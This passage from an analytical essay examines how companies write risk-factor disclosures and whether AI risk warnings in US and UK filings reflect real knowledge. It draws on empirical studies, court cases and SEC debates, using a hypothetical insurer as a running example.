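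Even the better performers repeated much of their text. The median similarity score was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones, compared with a typical score of about 0.01 between the risk factors of two different companies. Companies also added warnings when their litigation risk rose but did not remove them when it fell.

Most of this evidence supports the skeptics. Low-risk companies presumably knew about as much about their businesses in 2004 as in 2006, so the rule must explain much of the sudden growth in their disclosures. Some companies may still have learned something by questioning their managers for the first time to fill the new section, but the published reports don't show whether a company did this or simply hired a lawyer to write it.

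One result fits the skeptics' view less well. When disclosure was voluntary, the companies most afraid of lawsuits wrote text that was more readable, more often revised and more closely related to the later volatility of their shares. Fear of litigation seems to have improved their warnings by making them more thorough, though thoroughness can add pages of remote possibilities as well as useful detail.

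The SEC's 2020 amendments did not shorten the risk factor section at first. Deloitte (2021) reviewed 439 S&P 500 companies after the change and found that 79 percent had lengthened their risk factors, with the average rising from about 12 pages to about 13. Some of the increase came from Covid-19 and from the summaries that the SEC now required of companies with long sections.

### How judges and SEC staff treated vague text

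Cazier and colleagues then tested whether vague text gets better treatment. They measured how long each company's risk factors were, how rarely they named people, places, organizations, dates or amounts, and how standardized they were. Standardization was the share of words in sentences that rely heavily on three-word phrases common in the company's industry. The researchers compared the length and vagueness of each company's text with those of a similar competitor's, so that a company would not look wordy merely because its business was complicated.

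For the court test, they found 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge ruled explicitly on the warnings, and matched them to 231 annual reports. Judges were less likely to rule against longer and vaguer warnings. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of vagueness lowered the probability of an adverse ruling by 13.7 percent, and the same move in length lowered it by 7.6 percent. Standardized wording made no significant difference after they controlled for length and vagueness. The effect of length weakened when they controlled for the topics each company discussed.

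In a footnote, Cazier and colleagues say that their result for vagueness seems to come more from names than from numbers. A company such as Fenmoor might therefore take some risk by naming the supplier of its chatbot's language model, but less by reporting that its claims model makes 70 percent of first offers. The sample is small, though, and few of the warnings can have concerned anything like AI.

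The SEC test covered 33,725 annual reports, of which 1,607 drew a comment letter about risk factors in the following year. Length did not affect the likelihood of a letter here. Companies whose wording resembled that of their industry were less likely to receive one, but the effect was modest, with a difference of about 0.5 percent between the 25th and 75th percentiles of similarity. Wording common across all industries was not linked to fewer letters. Cazier and colleagues suggest that SEC reviewers, who specialize by industry, treat an industry's usual text as the standard.

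They also read 200 of the SEC's letters. The most frequent complaint was a lack of specificity, as one would expect from the rules. But 57 letters asked a company to add a risk factor, while only 7 asked it to remove one. A company that follows this correspondence will learn to make its risk section longer and to write it like its competitors', since that gives it the best chance of avoiding a letter.

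These are correlations. Companies that write long, vague warnings may have better lawyers, who also write better briefs, and Cazier and colleagues say they cannot rule out such explanations. The court sample includes only companies that shareholders had already sued. Still, the association runs against the official guidance, which calls for concise and specific text. The researchers started from earlier studies that had linked long or generic risk factors to stock market costs, such as a higher cost of capital. Better treatment by judges and the SEC would explain why companies accept those costs.

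### Borrowed warnings

Companies copy each other's risk disclosures, as we would expect if courts and reviewers reward familiar wording. In the published version of their study, Cazier and colleagues report that when a judge approves a company's risk factors, other companies in the industry borrow the language more often. Judges' rulings also prompt these companies to lengthen their own risk-factor sections. In one case, a federal court approved a company's warning partly because it was "virtually identical" to language the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had already accepted.

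The 2018 working paper includes rare evidence from someone who helps write these sections. An audit director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of risk factors, which it uses to help clients prepare their own. The firm also keeps a database of SEC comment letters, which it can use to estimate how likely a client's text is to draw one. This is one person's account of one firm, but it describes a process in which a company can produce an acceptable risk factor without interviewing any of its engineers.

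The Covid-19 pandemic provided a good test of copying, because thousands of companies had to describe the same new risk at about the same time. The law professors Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard examined annual and quarterly reports that 3,000 companies filed between January 2020 and the end of 2023. In an excerpt on the law firm Allen Matkins's blog, they describe "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures. The copied text then changed slowly, even when the facts changed. They conclude that companies tailor their disclosures only when doing so brings benefits beyond satisfying the SEC.

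In early 2020, the law firm BCLP told companies to use their disclosure controls and to consult operating units and personnel, technology, legal and finance staff about the effects of the pandemic. Some companies surely did so and then copied other companies' wording anyway. A restaurant chain knew which of its dining rooms had closed and how much money it was losing, even if it copied its risk factors. At least for Covid-19, then, copied text is not good evidence that a company didn't understand its own situation.

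Like Covid-19, AI is a new risk that nearly every company had to write about within a few years, but its effects are easier for a company to overlook. Closed restaurants show up in the accounts within days, while a hiring screen can rank older applicants lower for years without anyone noticing. Copied AI warnings might therefore conceal ignorance more often than copied Covid-19 warnings did, but none of these studies can show that.

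Copied disclosures tend to be generic and brief. According to Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*, a report for the Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute found that companies often discussed even their most common risks, such as competition and regulation, in generic terms. When companies did describe specific steps to reduce a risk, they often used only a few words or a sentence. In AI disclosures, the description of those steps would be the most useful part, since it would cover testing and monitoring.

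### Evidence that risk factors are informative

Risk factors differ between companies, which weakens the skeptics' case. In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) examined 9,076 annual reports from 2005 to 2008, the first years in which the section was compulsory. They sorted more than 300 risk-related words into financial, tax, legal, economy-wide and company-specific categories. They compared companies' use of these words with independent signs of their exposure, such as debt, tax rate and share volatility before the report.

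Riskier companies wrote more about risk and devoted more of the section to the kinds of risk they faced. Companies with heavy debts, for example, used more words about debt. When a company disclosed more than its past reports and circumstances would predict, its shares tended to fall around the filing date and to be more volatile afterwards. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the section is informative on average, but allow that companies could make it more informative.

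This is good evidence against the view that risk factors are pure ritual. But the researchers had to measure exposure with public data, so they could only show that the text reflects risks already visible from outside. A company knows its debts because accounting rules make it count them, while nobody makes Fenmoor count its chatbot's mistakes. Campbell and colleagues' result suggests that lawyers will describe a risk in proportion to its size when the size is on the balance sheet, but it doesn't show what they do when nobody has measured the risk.

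Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific the warnings were. They used software to count names of people, places and organizations, amounts of money, percentages, dates and times, then divided the total by the number of words in the section. To check this measure, they had accounting students rate 95 risk factor sections by hand. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's, which is reasonable but far from perfect agreement.

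In a sample of 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, the average risk-factor section contained about five specific words in every hundred, a lower share than in the rest of the 10-K. These sections grew longer over the period, but specific details increased more slowly than the surrounding text.

Share prices moved slightly more when a company's risk section was more specific. A section one standard deviation more specific was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, up or down, in the three days around the filing, when the average movement was 4 percent. Amounts of money and dates contributed most. Hope and colleagues then compared the same specificity scores with share price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory, and found no effect. That makes it less likely that some permanent feature of the companies explains the result.

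They also collected 627 observations from reports by Morgan Stanley analysts, who forecast a best, worst and central case for each share. An analyst who understands a company's risks should give a wide range when the share price later proves hard to predict. The analysts did so only for the companies with the most specific risk factors. The data come from one bank, and better analysts might choose to cover companies that explain themselves well, which could also explain the result.

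Companies may forgo any benefits of specific disclosure to keep information from competitors, as well as to avoid lawsuits. Hope and colleagues found that companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specific risk factors, presumably for competitive reasons. Companies that build their own AI are often in this group, so some of the best-informed companies may publish some of the vaguest text.

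The measure has limits that matter for AI. By its rules, Fenmoor's boilerplate and moderate drafts would both score zero, although the moderate one names three uses of AI and two ways it can fail. In the substantive draft, the software should count "70 percent", "$38 million" and the two mentions of 2026. It should miss the 212 chatbot errors, the figure that would take the most work to produce, because a plain number is not one of the seven kinds it counts. A lawyer who knew nothing about Fenmoor's AI could raise the score by writing that AI errors might harm the company's business in Ohio, Texas and Florida.

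None of these studies compares the text with a company's internal records either, so they cannot distinguish caution from ignorance. Court cases occasionally make such records public.

### Warnings about risks that have already occurred

Lawsuits over the word "could" are the most serious legal obstacle to hedging. In the case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, shareholders alleged that Google had found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed hundreds of thousands of users' private data to outside developers for three years. According to Casebriefs' *In Re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, Google's legal and policy staff warned that disclosing the problems would bring immediate scrutiny from regulators, and the company chose to conceal them. Justia's *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc* (2021) adds that Alphabet kept making general statements about cybersecurity risk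 and reported no material changes to its risk factors.

A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived part of it in June 2021 (*In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2021). The court held that the shareholders had plausibly alleged a misleading omission, because Alphabet had described events as hypothetical when they had allegedly already occurred (Cooley PubCo, 2021). It also found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the company intended to deceive. Jenkins (2021) points to the quarterly reports, where companies must update their risk factors for material changes. An investor who read there that nothing material had changed could reasonably believe that Google had found no such problem.

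The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to Facebook in 2023. Shareholders had sued over the company's statements about improper access to users' data and about its investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained such data. According to the court's summary on Docket Alarm (2023), the judges held that some of the risk statements could be false because they warned of what "could" happen when it already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. The ruling therefore stands in the Ninth Circuit, but other appeals courts can still disagree. The SEC has also brought cases over cybersecurity warnings that companies worded as hypothetical.

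Both courts were deciding whether the shareholders' allegations were strong enough for the lawsuits to continue, and neither had found that the companies committed fraud. But a lawsuit that survives a motion to dismiss is expensive enough for the defendant to change how Fenmoor approaches disclosure.

Suppose Fenmoor knows about the $38 million in hail claims, the amount is material, and the company files the boilerplate draft anyway. Its lawyers now include in their estimate a 3 percent chance of a $20 million lawsuit over the statement that AI errors "could" harm its results. That adds $600,000 to the expected cost of boilerplate, bringing it to $887,500, so it is no longer cheaper than the substantive draft at $582,500.

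Fenmoor has an easier option than publishing everything, however. It can keep the boilerplate and add one true sentence about the hail claims. Investors would then learn the most important fact, but nothing about the monitoring, the chatbot or the supplier. Days after the Alphabet ruling, a law firm advised companies in a note on Mondaq to consider an even smaller change, a disclaimer saying that a listed risk may already have occurred. It also told them to avoid reporting "no material changes" when there had been one. Any company could truthfully include such a disclaimer, so it would tell investors nothing about a particular one. It is doubtful that the disclaimer would protect a company that was concealing a known, material loss.

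The case law also has the awkward effect of protecting companies that have not looked for problems. Shareholders who sue for securities fraud must show that the company intended to deceive them or was at least reckless. In the Alphabet case, the staff's warning helped show that the company knew about the problem. At Fenmoor, the word "hail" in the lawyers' spreadsheet could do the same. If the claims department had never traced the losses to the model, nobody could accuse the company of hiding the connection.

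Such ignorance gives limited protection, because a company that ignores clear signs of trouble, such as reopened claims worth $38 million, may still be reckless. But an untested hiring screen may show no signs of trouble, and the rulings on hypothetical risks create no duty to test it.

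## The case for relying on existing disclosure rules

Fenmoor must already report an AI failure that would matter to a reasonable investor. SEC chairman Paul Atkins and commissioner Hester Peirce think this duty is enough and oppose a separate disclosure item for AI. They argue from legal principle and the SEC's experience with other rules, but cite no evidence from inside companies about what managers know.

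### The argument against an AI item

Atkins (2025), in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, responded to the committee on the day it voted for AI-specific disclosures. He said the SEC should care less about how new a technology is than about whether current rules already give investors material information about it. He added that AI can already appear in a filing through its effect on financial results, as a risk factor, or as part of the business model. Fenmoor could report under existing rules how its claims model affects costs, how the model might fail and how many claims it handles.

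In March 2026, Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, warned financial regulators and industry that if every new technology leads to new line items, "disclosure swiftly loses its discipline", and that too much information can obscure more than it reveals. The Supreme Court had the same worry in *TSC Industries v. Northway*. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a shareholder *might* consider it important, but the Supreme Court required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would*, partly because a lower bar could lead companies to bury shareholders in trivia. Atkins cited that passage when he opened the review of Regulation S-K.

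Atkins's main example of overload is executive pay. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, a speech from February 2026, he said that two decades of piecemeal additions had made the pay rules long and complex. One commenter told the SEC that the required comparison of pay with performance confused investors, and that companies had to publish further explanations as a result. An AI item could grow in the same way, even if it started with three short questions.

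Peirce worries that the SEC would have to define a technology that keeps changing, and asked why it should do so when the companies using the technology could define it themselves. A disclosure item drafted in 2021 around prediction models might have missed chatbots. But this objection has little force against the advisory committee's proposal, which lets each company write its own definition. Peirce (2024) had earlier suggested treating AI as regulators treated the internet, with guidance when firms ask for it. She also pointed to a 2023 SEC proposal on brokers' and investment advisers' use of predictive analytics, which critics feared would scare legitimate firms away from useful technology.

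The committee had complained that AI disclosures were uneven. Peirce replied that a newly listed company with a handful of employees uses AI differently from a global one, so their reports should differ. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why two insurers with similar claims models might report differently, which could happen if only one had examined its model. The Commission was divided. Caroline Crenshaw, then its only Democrat, called the recommendation "very helpful" in the SEC's *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025).

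The history of risk factors suggests that a broad materiality standard can also produce clutter when companies fear lawsuits, which weakens the argument about overload. When Atkins, then a commissioner, supported making risk factors compulsory in annual reports in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on what worried management most. The section is now one of the longest in the average 10-K, and Atkins calls it "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". He concedes that Item 105, which limits the section to material risks, is probably not to blame.

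### What investors need and what the SEC should steer

Atkins and Peirce say that current rules give investors what they need to know about AI, and that securities law should not steer how companies manage it. A person can accept either claim without the other.

Peirce bases her view of the SEC's role on the idea that its disclosure rules are "merit-neutral", meaning that a company may run its business badly and still sell shares if it tells investors the truth. Atkins objects in particular to "comply or explain" rules, such as the one that requires a company without a nominating committee to tell investors why its board thinks that appropriate. He says many companies would rather form the committee than appear deficient, whether or not they need one, and he calls this "regulation by shaming". He makes an exception where Congress has ordered such a rule, as it did in 2002 when it told the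 SEC to make companies disclose whether their audit committees include a financial expert and, if not, why not.

This objection, like Peirce's worry about a superfluous AI committee, is that disclosure items change conduct but may not do so usefully. Someone who wants companies to understand their AI could share that doubt and look to other laws instead. Securities law reaches only companies that sell securities to the public, so a privately owned insurer could use the same hiring screen and never file a 10-K. Securities law also leaves out harm to applicants that costs shareholders little, and a larger company can leave more such harm unreported. Employment law, insurance regulation or a state AI statute can require a test to protect the people affected, and a regulator can ask to see the results. This only helps if such laws exist and someone enforces them. An investor who thinks current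 filings disclose too little about AI would still have reason to want an AI item.

### The SEC's 2026 rulemaking

Atkins wants to cut existing duties as well as avoid new ones. In a speech two days before the committee's vote, he said interest groups, politicians and at times the SEC itself had "weaponized" disclosure to advance social and political agendas, according to PLI's *Chairman Atkins' Speech*. The D&O Diary reports that he also complained of "regulatory creep". He proposes tying disclosure to financial materiality and scaling it to a company's size and maturity.

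The SEC's agenda includes letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and rescinding the climate disclosure rules, according to LexBlog's *Updated SEC Rulemaking Agenda Published* (2026). The climate rules are the closest parallel to AI. The SEC adopted them in March 2024 and suspended them a month later while courts reviewed them, so they never took effect. In May 2026 it proposed withdrawing them. According to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), companies would still have to assess climate matters under the general rules and might have to report material ones. Atkins makes a similar point about AI, for which the SEC has no special rule to withdraw.

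The SEC's pay proposal of November 13 shows how far it may go in cutting disclosure. Most companies would report the pay of two executives instead of five, and the threshold for reporting an executive's perks would rise from $10,000 to $150,000, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026). The proposal would not change the rules on risk factors (Item 105 of Regulation S-K) or cybersecurity (Item 106, the basis for Item 1C), because neither is on the list of rules to amend in the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026).

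Changes to those two items would fit better under a separate agenda entry, "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices". Commissioner Uyeda has already suggested simplifying Item 106 so that it does not shame companies or indirectly push them into particular practices, according to BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. If the SEC agreed, it would trim the rule that supporters of an AI item use as their model. Other existing items are also stricter than the chairman would like. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026), a research group's submission to the SEC, lists the lack of a materiality qualifier for line items as a feature of Regulation S-K.

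Atkins has floated a new safe harbor for risk factors, alongside his idea of a shared list of common risks. Under it, a company would not commit a material omission by leaving out the effects of publicized events that are likely to affect most companies. This could improve AI disclosure. If Fenmoor no longer needed its boilerplate sentence as protection, it might delete the sentence, and anything it still wrote about AI would more likely be specific to Fenmoor.

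Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault (2026), in *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling*, warn that the changes could harm investors, whom their law firm represents in court. They ask whether Facebook, which paid $100 million to settle the SEC's case over its risk warnings, could have escaped liability by treating the misuse of its users' data as a risk common to most companies. They also object that Atkins, by referring to what "keeps management up at night," judges materiality from the managers' point of view instead of the investor's. Atkins does not seem to be abandoning the reasonable-shareholder test, which he repeated in his March speech on AI. But his phrase is a poor guide to AI risk, because a manager who has never tested the hiring screen has no reason to worry about it.

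### Materiality as a filter

Suppose Fenmoor's lawyers want to know whether the chatbot's mistakes are material. Accountants often start with 5 percent of earnings, which for Fenmoor is $15 million, though SEC staff warn against relying on a percentage alone. The company's log contains 212 mistakes. Assume that the chatbot promised flood coverage each time, that floods hit 2 percent of these customers each year and do $90,000 of damage to each home, and that courts make Fenmoor pay. The expected cost is 212 × 0.02 × $90,000, or about $380,000 a year, so the lawyers can reasonably leave the mistakes out of the company's disclosures.

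But if the employees who check conversations read only one in 40, the true number of mistakes is probably about 8,480 and the expected cost is about $15.3 million, which the lawyers would have to take seriously. The chatbot is the same in both cases, and the answer depends on whether anyone asked how Fenmoor compiled the log. A company with no log could not do the calculation and would probably disclose nothing.

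Atkins and Peirce could reply that the example supports them, because a company that applies the materiality test honestly has to do this work. That is true, but the general rules do not require Fenmoor to write the calculation down or show it to anyone. The materiality test works well as a filter, but only for facts that somebody has already collected.

Some of the rules cover only what a company already knows. In the 10-K's discussion of financial results, companies must describe "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. If Fenmoor's finance department had kept treating the $38 million in reopened hail claims as ordinary storm losses, investors would have seen the cost in its accounts but not the cause. They might have blamed bad weather, while the model would have kept underestimating roof damage in every hailstorm until somebody corrected it.

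Shareholders also have little power to punish companies for leaving information out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the misleading-statements part of the SEC's main antifraud rule, even if Regulation S-K required the missing information. They must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still act against a company that omits required information, but it must first learn of the omission.

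### The reply from disclosure controls

Defenders of the current rules rightly respond that companies must already have disclosure controls to bring reportable facts to the people who sign their filings, and that the SEC can penalize a company for inadequate procedures without proving that it misled anyone. On this view, Fenmoor cannot excuse its silence about the chatbot by saying that nobody told the lawyers, because it has a duty to make sure they are told.

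The strength of this answer depends on how much information the procedures have to cover. In February 2023 the SEC settled a case against Activision Blizzard, a video game company, for $35 million. Activision had told investors that its business depended on attracting and keeping employees. The SEC found that the company had no adequate procedures for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct from its business units, so managers could not judge whether the complaints included anything they needed to disclose. The SEC did not find that Activision's risk factors were false. The settlement also covered a separate violation of a whistleblower rule.

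If the SEC applied the same reasoning to AI, the existing rules would require companies to examine their AI systems a good deal. Once Fenmoor named AI errors as an important risk, even in a boilerplate warning, it would need a way to collect reports of those errors from the claims department and the call center. This reading of the rules would best address the problem of unexamined AI, but Peirce, a leading defender of the current rules, rejected it in her Activision dissent. She objected that the Commission was stretching the rule beyond information that companies have to disclose. On her narrower reading, the procedures would not cover the chatbot's mistakes unless somebody recognized them as reportable.

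Even the broader reading would leave a gap when nobody complains about a system. Activision only had to gather complaints its employees had already made, and Fenmoor could gather its customers' complaints about the chatbot in the same way. But rejected job applicants are unlikely to complain about a ranking they never see, so unless Fenmoor tests the hiring screen, its disclosure controls have nothing about it to collect.

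## What AI risk disclosures reveal about what companies know

Fenmoor can leave its hiring screen out of the 10-K whether or not anyone has tested it, so a reader learns little from a single report but might learn more from thousands. If companies learn about their AI as they write about it, their descriptions should become more specific over the years, and some of the failures they know about should turn up in their filings. Researchers have checked both using published text. None saw a company's internal records, although one team compared the text with an outside record of AI failures.

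### The rise in AI warnings

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. Their software found more than 110,000 matches for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake". They checked 385 of these by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not estimate how many mentions the search missed, so the true shares may be slightly higher.

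The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. The share that mentioned it in the section describing their business rose more slowly, from 12 percent to nearly 25 percent. Companies wrote an average of 2.7 sentences on AI risk in 2024, which leaves little room to describe several systems and how each can fail.

In 2024, 26 percent of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in their business section, while only 7 percent did the reverse. This doesn't necessarily mean that a quarter of companies worry about AI without using it. Some were warning about other people's AI. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company in the researchers' sample, wrote that attackers with tools such as AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and more serious. Fenmoor could write the same sentence without knowing anything about its own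 systems. Other companies may use AI in ways too minor to mention in the business section, as Fenmoor does when it screens job applicants. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also suggest that the SEC's warnings about AI washing may have made companies more reluctant to advertise their AI than to warn about it.

Disclosure of AI risk is more common among the largest companies. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* cites a count by the Autonomy Institute, a British research organization, which found that 380 companies in the S&P 500 added or lengthened a warning about AI in their 2025 filings. At least 76 percent of them therefore now name the risk, compared with the figure of about 60 percent that the Investor Advisory Committee cited. Two in five mentioned cyber threats from AI, and at least 100 mentioned bias in the inputs or outputs of AI systems.

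Bundschuh and Fassbach, an insurance broker and a lawyer, reviewed 26 companies' 10-Ks for The D&O Diary and called fiscal 2025 a "watershed moment" for transparency about AI. The larger counts support that description in terms of how much companies disclose.

### What 50 companies wrote

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI sentences in 50 companies' reports for 2024 to find out what the warnings contained. They chose the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 more that had named AI as a risk for the first time that year without mentioning it in their business sections. They found 495 sentences and kept 444 after dropping headings and bare remarks such as "we use AI". Two researchers independently sorted each sentence into legal, competitive, reputational and societal risks. They agreed on 82 to 95.5 percent of the sentences, depending on the category,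 and settled the rest by discussion.

Legal risks came up most often, followed by competitive ones. Companies worried about the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act, lawsuits over intellectual property, and falling behind their rivals. A lawyer could write about all of these risks from news coverage. The societal category included misuse by criminals, breaches of privacy, discrimination and technical failure, and only some of those sentences were about the company's own systems.

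The ten technology giants, which presumably knew the most about AI, mentioned technical limits such as bias and opacity less often than companies outside the technology industry did. The giants tended to attribute societal risks to outside causes, such as faulty data or people who misuse their models. Meta warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with AI technologies.

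A few companies were more forthcoming. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, wrote that neither its manager nor the companies it invests in could "fully validate this process and its accuracy", referring to the way AI turns inputs into outputs. This is one of the more informative sentences in the sample, but in it the fund admits that its manager and those companies do not fully understand a system. Specific disclosures are therefore not necessarily a sign of understanding.

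Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say boilerplate was common in all three groups, but they had no systematic way to measure it, and 50 companies is a small sample.

### How much of the UK text is substantive

Jaworski and Sutton did measure it, with the same three-level scale used to sort Fenmoor's drafts into boilerplate, moderate and substantive. They applied it to 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 UK-listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026. Software first picked out every passage containing an AI term, with two paragraphs of context on each side. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labeled each passage by whether it described the company's use of AI, a risk, a supplier or an actual harm. In a second pass, the model graded the passages on use, risk and suppliers from 1 (boilerplate) to 3 (substantive).

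AI risk appeared in 2.8 percent of the 2020 reports and 41.2 percent of the 2025 reports (643 of 1,561). That rise closely resembles the American one, although the UK has no SEC and no Item 105. Only 67 of the 2025 reports, or 4.3 percent, were graded substantive on AI risk.

Boilerplate was also uncommon, at about 11 percent of the reports that named a risk. Most of the rest, 78.5 percent, were moderate. The typical UK company names an area of risk, such as compliance with AI regulation, but doesn't explain how the harm would come about or what the company is doing to prevent it. Jaworski and Sutton's example of a substantive disclosure describes a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act. To write that truthfully, a company must have counted its high-risk systems, which requires at least a partial inventory.

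The grading rule probably makes companies look vaguer than they are. Each report gets the grade that most of its AI risk passages received, with ties going to the higher grade. If Fenmoor published its paragraph about the hail claims alongside three moderate passages about regulation, competition and hackers, its report would be graded moderate. The share of reports with at least one substantive passage is therefore probably higher than 4.3 percent, though the published figures do not show by how much.

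The 2025 figures also count individual reports, and the 1,561 reports came from 884 companies because some filed the same report in two formats or on two exchanges. Counting by company makes little difference to the main result, with 41.6 percent of companies naming AI risk.

To validate the method, the researchers compared the model's labels with a person's on 474 passages from 30 reports by 15 companies. The model identified 97 percent of the passages that described an AI risk. Of the passages it labeled as risks, 82 percent were correct, so it overcounts somewhat. It was much worse at sorting risks into ten finer categories, where its average overlap with the person's choices was 0.33 (1 means identical choices).

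Three weaknesses remain. The validation scores cover the labels but not the three-level grade, which Jaworski and Sutton ask readers to treat as approximate. Only one person did the labeling, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The researchers rechecked only the passages where that person and the model disagreed, so any mistake both made would have remained. The rise from 2.8 to 41.2 percent is far too large for such errors to explain, but the 4.3 percent figure is less certain.

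The Companies Act requires companies on both the London Stock Exchange's Main Market and AIM, its market for smaller companies, to describe their principal risks. Among 2025 reports, 57.8 percent of those from Main Market companies named AI risk, compared with 6.4 percent of those from AIM companies. AIM companies are exempt from the stricter listing and governance rules, but they also have smaller staffs and probably use less AI, so the rules alone cannot explain the gap. The low rate among companies that run data centers and similar infrastructure is harder to explain, because more than half of their reports described using AI but only 2 of 20 named it as a risk.

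### Four explanations for vague text

Jaworski and Sutton offer four explanations for the shortage of substantive text and do not choose between them. Hedged language may be the convention in annual reports for any new risk, whatever a company knows. Boards may lack the procedures, expertise or internal data to be specific. Companies may mention AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. Or they may fear that details will bring lawsuits or frighten investors, which is how skeptics explain vague risk factors in general.

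Of the possible causes, only a lack of procedures and data implies that companies do not understand their AI. If that were the main cause, one might expect the text to improve as companies gained experience. Among reports that name AI risk, however, the share that are substantive has stayed at about 10 percent since 2023. This seems to count against the idea that companies are learning as they write.

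About 187 reports named AI as a risk in 2023, and about 23 of them (12 percent) were substantive. In 2025, 67 of 643 were (10 percent). This lack of improvement is weaker evidence than it looks that companies aren't learning from disclosure, because most of the 2025 reports came from companies new to the subject. Suppose the companies behind the first 187 reports had learned a great deal, so that 37 of their 2025 reports (20 percent) were substantive. Only 30 of the other 456 reports (7 percent) would then be substantive, and the overall share would still be 10 percent. Finding out whether companies improve with practice would require following the same companies from year to year.

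A change in the UK's corporate governance code may lead companies to write more specifically about AI. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the boards of companies that apply the code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. Jaworski and Sutton call this the closest existing lever for more concrete text about AI, although the code does not regulate how specific a risk disclosure must be. The first reports under the new provision should appear in 2027. More specific reports could mean that boards have learned more about their AI, or only that boards have less freedom to be vague.

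### Failures that newspapers reported and companies left out

Another way to test disclosure is to look in the filings for AI failures that have already happened. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, did this with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI that draws mainly on news reports.

The researchers began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026. They discarded most because the organization responsible was private, foreign-listed or impossible to identify with confidence. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies listed in the US. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238. For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports (Forms 10-K, 10-Q and 8-K) from the following 12 months for the product or event, the type of technology and the type of harm. They also read the risk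 factors and legal proceedings in the first annual report after the incident, even when the search had found nothing.

They sorted each incident by the most informative passage they found. Suppose a newspaper had reported that Fenmoor's chatbot promised customers flood coverage they did not have. The second column gives invented text that would put this incident in each category, and the third gives the number of real incidents in that category.

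| Category | What Fenmoor might write | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | "In June our chatbot wrongly told customers that their policies covered floods." | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence | "A state regulator is investigating our communications with policyholders." | 3 |
| A general warning about the same technology or harm | "Chatbots may give customers inaccurate answers." | 278 |
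| Nothing related | (no text) | 22 |

Companies identified the incident itself in 1.3 percent of cases, or 2.3 percent (7 incidents) if mentions of its legal consequences are included. Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm involved. Among the rest, a company whose chatbot had invented facts might, for example, have warned only that generative AI raises copyright questions.

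With so few disclosed incidents, a handful of mistakes could change the result, and Chincholikar and Chawla checked for them. A second coding of 68 incidents agreed with the first in 85 percent of cases but disagreed on all three incidents in the legal category. The number of disclosed incidents is between 5 and 7, depending on how those three are classified. The researchers also read every relevant filing in full for 40 incidents in the bottom two categories and found no disclosure that the search had missed. Finding none in 40 cases is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7 percent. Applied to all 300 undisclosed incidents, that rate would mean about 22 missed disclosures and a total of 29 out of 307, so a reader of the filings would still learn of only roughly 9 percent of incidents.

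### Why the gap does not show a breach of duty

Chincholikar and Chawla call the undisclosed incidents a "disclosure shadow" and stress that the term implies no wrongdoing. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period, so they had to disclose one only if it was material or some other rule required it. Most incidents in the database probably had no noticeable effect on a company's finances. A company may also have discussed the failure in an earnings call, a press release or a blog post, none of which the researchers searched. In 22 cases the company was only loosely connected to the harm, because it had only hosted what somebody else did with AI or the database merely mentioned it.

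Company size matters too. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024. Accountants use 5 percent of earnings as a starting point for materiality, so an AI failure there would have to cost about $5 billion to look material on numbers alone. Meta, Tesla, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had 254 of the incidents and disclosed 3 in some form, or about 1 percent. The other 16 companies had 53 incidents and disclosed 4, or about 8 percent. This difference fits a materiality threshold that rises with company size, but three of those four disclosures came from General Motors, so the comparison is weak evidence.

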